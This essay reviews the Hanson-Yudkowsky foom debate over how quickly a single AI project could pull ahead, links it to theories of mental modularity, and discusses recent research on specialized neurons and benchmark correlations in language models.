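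### Hanson's mind of many tools

In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that human brains are smart mainly because they contain "many powerful not-fully-general modules" and use many of them for each task. He thought that how the modules are organized matters a little, but that having more and better modules matters much more. This was his main reason for doubting foom. If intelligence consists of many parts that each take a lot of work to develop, there may be no powerful general theory for one project to discover first.

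Hanson supports this view of intelligence with analogies from other fields. Cryptographers have no general way to break all codes, and instead know many specific things about particular codes and their weaknesses. Finance theory describes the overall spread of returns but is little help in predicting the price of a particular share. One reader objected that Hanson had mixed systems that are hard to predict because of a fixed limit with systems that are hard to predict because people respond to each new theory in a way that makes it useless. Share prices are of the second kind, and codes largely are too, because their designers want them to be unbreakable. A mind learning about chemistry or bridges has no such opponent, so these analogies are weak evidence about how hard most of the world is to understand.

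Hanson stated the argument more fully in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), where he contrasted a mind's architecture, meaning its general design, with its content, the many specific things it knows and can do. He expected future AI systems to owe their abilities mainly to content and computing power. He gave as reasons that most of the value of innovation comes from small improvements, that veteran AI researchers tend to see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that recent successes, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, owed more to cheaper hardware and to combining many contributions.

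Hanson also appealed to the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko used rules of thumb that could modify one another. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's design and had complained in 2002 that hardly anyone reused its ideas. But Lenat concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content, since the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. He then built Cyc, an enormous store of everyday knowledge. Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind. If so, Cyc is poor evidence for Lenat's conclusion, because its failure would equally support Yudkowsky's view that the design lacked something.

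In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the interviewers read Hanson's passage about modules back to him and asked what might change his mind. He said that in industry, schools and companies, most of the value lies in a large number of specific tools, and that he saw no reason why intelligence should be different. He didn't mention Fodor, Cosmides or any experiment on reasoning. He suspected that people who expect a simple secret are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, and assume he had five things that were better, not 100,000. But Hanson accepted that big, sudden innovations in AI would count against his view, as would important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

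Hanson's own writing weakens his argument from software. *Irreducible Detail* cites ordinary software as another case of intelligence built from modules. But in *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), Hanson cited Conway's law, which holds that a program's structure tends to reflect that of the organization that wrote it. He inferred that the problems that software solves often don't demand any particular division into modules. If so, the number of modules in software shows little about how many a mind needs.

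Readers have linked both men to evolutionary psychology. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought Hanson "appears to be heavily influenced" by the hypothesis that the brain's modules evolved separately. In *You aren't really engaging with the evidence*, another commenter grouped the Yudkowsky of about 2009 with him. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper largely supports this. Hanson may share only vocabulary with the hypothesis, and his argument doesn't need it, because a tool a person learns counts as much as one that evolved.

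The argument needs the tools to be both numerous and necessary. In a 2016 mailing-list thread titled *sciam blog article*, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably runs one fairly uniform algorithm. Hanson replied that even if much of the brain is simple, the remaining parts might take a long time to replace. Smigrodzki agreed that parts such as the brainstem are intricate, but thought an AI could do without them because they regulate the gut rather than do intellectual work. Hanson's reply works only if some of the intricate parts are needed for thinking.

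### Kurzban and the press secretary

Hanson drew on one defender of massive modularity, the psychologist Robert Kurzban, though not to make a point about AI. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2011), Kurzban argued that people contradict themselves because their minds consist of many specialized modules that don't always work together, so one can hold a belief that another rejects. Fodor reviewed the book in the London Review of Books and described how Kurzban's "press secretary" announces a person's views to the world and tries to reconcile the modules' beliefs.

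Fodor once wrote that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, and it had better be him. Kurzban quoted this and replied that he didn't know what Fodor meant by "somebody" or "in charge". Fodor stated the worry more precisely in his review. People who believe P and believe Q usually also believe "P and Q", but if the two beliefs belong to modules that barely communicate, something else has to combine them.

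*Self-Deception*, a chapter of *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) by Kevin Simler and Hanson, argues that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly, and names Kurzban's book as one of two recent works that defend this theory. The argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. When two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. False beliefs and ignorance can help in a similar way, as long as other people notice them, and the chapter quotes Kurzban on this point.

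This shows that Kurzban influenced Hanson's account of motives. But Schelling's argument requires only that some information can affect what people do without their being aware of it, not that the mind is made of modules. In *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018), a podcast by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, Hanson said that the conscious mind is "more plausibly a press secretary" than a president or a king. The image matches Kurzban's, though that alone doesn't show where Hanson got it. Hanson's case against foom doesn't rest on this image.

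### IQ scores and chimpanzees

In June 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person whether the first groups to build self-improving AI would quickly control much more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. In his summary, Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered. The first was that people's scores on different mental tests share a "strong common IQ factor".

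The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which consists of Yudkowsky's remarks, gives this reason less prominence. He called the common factor "pretty weak evidence". He put more stress on the idea, absent from Hanson's list, that the brain seems to have a number of major systems that cooperate, much as the body has one big heart and not a hundred little ones. He had used the same comparison in 2002.

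Hanson offered other explanations for the common factor. People who are good at different things may marry each other and have children who are good at both. Being good at one task may help with another. Or some resource in the brain's chemistry may affect performance on every task. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have some feature of brain architecture that others lack.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper supports Hanson here. If complex machinery is common to the whole species, differences in IQ cannot come from some people having a major part that others lack. The common factor might still show that the parts depend heavily on one another, which was closer to Yudkowsky's point in the debate, but it is little evidence about undiscovered architectures.

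Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. He noted that chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, and that the two lines split roughly five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much complex machinery. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science and almost nothing to the economy. Kanzi, a bonobo (a separate but closely related species), picked up human skills by watching people teach his mother, but even he did no scientific work. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in architecture can have an enormous effect, because it allows a species to acquire content that its rivals cannot.

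Hanson attributed the difference to culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned more precisely, and they had more use for it because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. Culture does little for a species until it can accumulate, so a small improvement could have taken humans past that point. In the 2019 interview he listed the abilities involved, including watching others closely, copying their movements and controlling the sounds one makes. He thought modest improvements in each would have been enough.

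Kanzi's case suggests that exposure to human culture isn't sufficient, which doesn't contradict Hanson, since he never said it was. In both accounts, a modest change in the brain gave one species a lead that no other could match, so the two are closer than they look. Hanson's explanation doesn't require a major new architecture, but it still involves a threshold. He argued that chimpanzees lost out so completely because they could neither copy humans nor trade much with them, whereas people who came late to farming or industry could still make large gains.

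The debate also touched on how many discoveries it would take to build a mind. In the transcript, Yudkowsky mentions 1,000 deep insights but moments later estimates that "about ten more" are needed, and definitely not a thousand. The transcriber tidied up the wording, so the first figure may be a slip. Yudkowsky explained the lower figure by comparing what researchers already understood with what they didn't, and he admitted that it was largely intuition. Either figure is compatible with his picture of the brain, because one insight might explain how to build many parts and a single part might take many insights.

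### Whether many tools would keep the race close

Hanson's forecast depends on the inference that if intelligence consists of many tools, no single team will get far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that this follows only if different groups develop different tools, so that each group does only a small share of the work.

Suppose a mind needs 10,000 tools and each of 100 teams can make ten a year. If 99 of the teams share their results, they make 990 tools a year between them and finish in about ten years. The remaining team works in secret and would need a thousand years. If it builds an AI that makes tools ten times as fast, it still needs a hundred years. If the AI works a thousand times as fast, the team finishes in one year. The mind needs the same number of tools in every case, so the result depends on how much one system can speed up toolmaking and on whether other teams can copy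 it.

Hanson could reply that making tools is itself a broad skill, so it must also consist of many tools and will improve gradually. That is reasonable, and the example shows that a large advantage alone would not be enough. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he stressed that one team would have to become better at improving its system than the rest of the world combined. But the reply depends on innovation continuing to behave as it has when people did the innovating, and studies of the human mind cannot establish that it will.

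Hanson's other writings identify several ways one competitor could get ahead without a single great discovery. In 2008 he listed some fifteen factors that affect how far apart competitors finish. Besides dependence on a few crucial design choices, they included unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and how much information leaks to rivals. He thought leaks and shared standards had kept the gaps small in farming and industry. But leaks depend partly on what the competitors choose to do. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

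In 2017 Hanson wrote that activity concentrates in large firms and cities mostly because of economies of scale and network effects, not big innovations. An AI company might grow dominant in the same way, by using its profits to buy more computers and learning from its many customers which tools to improve.

Hanson's conclusion in his 2011 summary is narrower and easier to defend. He thought it unlikely that a new architecture would take one team "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". If most of intelligence is content, a tiny team has too much to acquire in that time, unless its system learns or invents faster than everyone else combined. The argument is much less reassuring about a team that is already large, or one that pulls ahead over several years.

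## What trained AI systems show about modules and general learning

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 and 2011, no artificial system was good at many different things, so they argued from brains, companies and older software. Since then, developers have trained large neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of millions or billions of connections to improve their output. Researchers can search these networks for specialized parts and disable those parts to see what goes wrong.

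### AlphaGo Zero and the toolbox

The two men returned to their argument in 2017, after the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it was trained partly on games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and was trained without human games. It played against itself, used the results to improve its estimates of which moves win, and repeated the process with the improved version. After three days, it played better than any human.

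In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view that no single AI can improve quickly because knowledge about each subject accumulates slowly. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. A single laboratory built it without needing components from an economy of specialist suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far out of professionals' reach, and no program redesigned itself along the way.

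Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, and that computer science already had many. Programs have long sorted lists and fitted trends to data far better than people can, but nobody has built a mind from such methods. Most software solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson expected more tools like AlphaGo Zero and saw no reason to think this was the last one needed. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems. The human brain was arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed.

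Hanson was right that Go can't show much about the rest of the world. A program can play millions of games against itself and always find out who won, which is not possible in medicine or politics. But AlphaGo Zero improved on its predecessor by removing complexity, which Hanson's general picture of software gives little reason to expect.

In the online discussion that followed, one reader objected that humans never evolved separate modules for chemistry or computer science. Another compared the mind to a toolbox, which is modular but doesn't contain one tool for building wardrobes and another for building chests of drawers. Each tool does a small part of many jobs, and together the tools can handle most jobs. So people's ability to learn chemistry counts only against the crude version of modularity, in which each task has its own module.

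A reader who leaned towards Hanson said two findings would move him the other way: scientific agreement that the brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated.

### Whether the brain learns its modules

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell had already argued for something close to the first finding. He published it on LessWrong and complained that the site's founding essays, mostly by Yudkowsky, relied heavily on Cosmides and Tooby's picture of a mind full of evolved mechanisms. Cannell thought the brain was a general learner, with evolution supplying a way of learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplying nearly everything else. On his view, an adult brain still contains modules, but they are learned.

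One of his reasons was that genes can hold only a limited amount of information. They could specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but not the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain.

His best evidence was an experiment published in 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. This region developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Similarly, some blind people learn to find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in the part of the cortex that normally handles vision.

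A commenter objected that brain regions specialize in much the same places in different people, and even in different species. When engineers retrain an artificial network from a new random starting point, however, its units specialize in a different arrangement. The commenter also asked why, if the cortex can learn anything, damage to one region can leave someone permanently unable to recognize faces. Cannell replied that location could explain the consistent layout. The visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there, and the need to keep connections short could determine the best place for other functions too. He added that people often recover from brain damage by slowly relearning what they lost.

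Geography is a reasonable explanation of the layout, and the ferret experiments make it hard to believe that genes specify in detail what each part of the cortex does. But another commenter noticed that the experiments only swapped one sense for another, so the cortex might still contain several types of region, each flexible only within its type. The experiments also didn't test motivation, where Cosmides and Tooby's arguments were strongest. Cannell himself thought that infants start with simple built-in tastes and fears, and that innate circuits in the brainstem help a newborn horse walk within hours.

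Cannell thought the evidence supported Hanson's side of the foom debate. If a mind learns to do nearly everything through one simple method, most of its ability comes from what it has learned and how much computing power it has, as Hanson had said. So a person can believe in a general learner without believing in foom, just as Yudkowsky could believe in foom while thinking the mind has many specialized parts.

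### Specialized parts in trained networks

If Cannell is right, artificial networks should also form specialized parts as they learn, and small ones do. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found that simple networks trained on many tasks developed groups of neurons that were active during only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that a network trained to recognize both faces and objects had split into two parts, one for faces and one for objects.

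In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in six language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. The researchers used 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, a different brain network supports each of these domains.

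For each task, Han and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One pair was 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In another, someone either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tire, and the model has to infer anger or gratitude. They estimated how much each artificial neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers and selected the top 0.1 percent for each task. These sets of neurons overlapped by 12.9 percent on average for two tasks in the same domain, but by only 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

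They then interfered with the neurons that mattered most for one task, by replacing their activity with what it would have been on the other problem in the pair, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 percent when they were not. Interfering with language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left reasoning largely intact. Interfering with neurons for physical reasoning produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. Social reasoning was less distinct, with accuracy falling by 7.9 percent within the domain and 2.0 percent outside it.

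These differences could come from vocabulary alone, since problems about people use different words from problems about objects. To check, the researchers examined GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that could not solve the reasoning problems. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions come from solving the problems and not just from recognizing their subject.

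Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling a few of them badly damaged one ability and left others mostly intact. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Different tasks do not always rely on separate units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes units that help both with inferring what people believe and with working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Disabling these units also made models worse at keeping track of things in a story. This fits the toolbox comparison, because both kinds of social reasoning require remembering who and what is where.

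Han and colleagues suggest that specialization prevents interference. Predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may require information about the suspects' motives, the logic of their alibis and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of this, their signals might mix, and learning about one subject might overwrite what the model had learned about another. Nothing in the training of these models rewards them for keeping neurons inactive, so they probably don't specialize to save energy, which is how some neuroscientists have explained specialization in the brain.

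The researchers compare this result to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, and suggest that modularity may be a general feature of intelligent systems. The comparison is somewhat weak because bats evolved wings independently of birds, whereas language models learn from text written by humans and may pick up human ways of dividing up the world.

None of this supports the idea that human modules are innate. Developers didn't build parts for grammar or social reasoning into these models, and the specialized neurons formed during training. Specialized parts of an adult brain could have formed the same way, even if damage can remove one and spare the rest. But the models don't show that human modules are learned. They are trained on far more language than any child could hear, and children may need an innate head start to learn from so much less.

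The results weaken one of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments. They held that no single standard of error could teach a learner about every domain. But a language model is trained mainly on one standard, how well it predicts the next word, and this training produced specialized parts for several domains. The argument is still strong for our ancestors' motives. A language model can learn from books that people should help their children and avoid poison, but the first people who wanted to do these things had no books.

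### Whether abilities rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. A model with specialized parts might instead be excellent at one thing and poor at another.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed the scores of 39 models as a psychologist would analyze IQ tests. Every correlation he could reliably calculate among eight benchmarks was positive, and the average was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. He also looked for the single combination of scores that best captures the differences among models. For 19 models tested on general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, this combination accounted for 90 percent of the variation:

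4.50 / 5 = 90%

Each of the five tests contributes one unit of variation, and the combination captures 4.50 of the five units, or 90 percent. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture about one unit, or somewhat more by chance. In humans, the equivalent figure is usually 40 to 60 percent.

This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent. He also found a drop from 92 to 77 percent between models released in the year to March 2024 and those released in the following six months. He attributed this drop to laboratories' growing specialization, but each group contained only seven models.

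Larger samples show a similar overall pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between those in the same category.

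It is hard to tell from benchmark scores alone whether one underlying ability drives them all. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Similarly, large hospitals may have better heart surgery and better maternity care than small ones because they have more money, without either department helping the other. Removing the trend over time from the scores doesn't solve this problem, because at any given time some AI companies can spend more on everything than others.

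Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The most important pattern in the scores after the general factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern was only just stronger than chance would produce, but newer models also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

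Models with high benchmark scores also don't always do well at real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch therefore tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October test gave six models 11 tasks, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65 percent.

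Epoch also tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for Epoch's employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index. A high general score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job as well as the people who do it. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) similarly describes Fable 5.2 as close to general intelligence but "jagged", because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

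Even a strong general factor across models would be compatible with modules inside each model, just as arm and leg length are correlated across people although someone with a broken arm can still walk. Krakauer's correlations describe differences in performance between models, while Han and colleagues' experiments examine what happens when part of one model stops working.

In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker accepted the statistical factor in IQ scores but denied that "general intelligence" was a meaningful goal for AI, and doubted that making language models larger would achieve it. Aaronson replied that a machine able to do what Einstein did, only much faster, would matter whatever it was called. The breadth of current models is stronger evidence against Pinker's doubts about scaling than against his objection to the term.

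Language models also provide some evidence for both sides of the foom debate. Hanson had predicted that content and computing power would matter most, and today's models depend on enormous amounts of both. But he had also admired Cyc, whose builders entered knowledge by hand, whereas a language model learns law, chemistry and cookery through the same training process. People who revisited the debate in 2023 still disagreed about how many discoveries language models had required. Some stressed the simplicity of the transformer, the network design that most language models use. Others cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small advances.

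### Language models and global inference

Fodor cited the failure of hand-written common-sense programs as evidence that nobody knew how to mechanize global inference. That evidence is now out of date, because a language model can explain what a kitchen fire means for people waiting for their dinner even though no programmer listed the relevant facts.

A transformer compares the current word with earlier words in the text and gives some of them more weight than others, as it learned to do during training. Its knowledge of the world is stored in the strengths of its connections, and the text activates some of this knowledge without the model checking every fact in turn. Samuels similarly suggested that a mind could have access to everything it knows without searching through all of it. Fodor's problem about relevance therefore seems to have a practical solution, at least for many everyday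 questions.

Fodor's argument about classical computation is harder to test this way. It concerned rules that operate on the form of sentence-like thoughts, such as the thought that no trains will run tomorrow. A language model represents information as long lists of numbers, and the effect of each number depends on many others. The computer running the model follows simple rules, but it applies them to these numbers, not to whole thoughts. So language models don't refute his narrow claim, but they do support Pinker's objection that Fodor considered too few kinds of computation. Fodor himself allowed that new tools might succeed.

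The specialized neurons are modules in Pinker's sense but probably not in Fodor's. Fodor denied that reasoning is modular, but he meant encapsulated modules, so these neurons don't show that he was wrong. Han and colleagues showed that damaging the neurons for physical reasoning mostly spares social reasoning, but not that those neurons are unable to use social information. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a shared store that later layers can read, so the design doesn't keep information about one subject separate from information about another.

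Their method could also miss general machinery, because it gives a neuron a score of zero if its activity is the same for both problems in a pair. A neuron that helped in the same way with 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and with thousands of other problems, would not appear among the most important.

Fodor also wanted a theory of how a mind selects what is relevant. A working system doesn't automatically provide one, because developers can train a model to select well without knowing how it does so. Researchers can now identify neurons that a model needs for a task, but they usually can't explain why the model used one relevant fact and not another.
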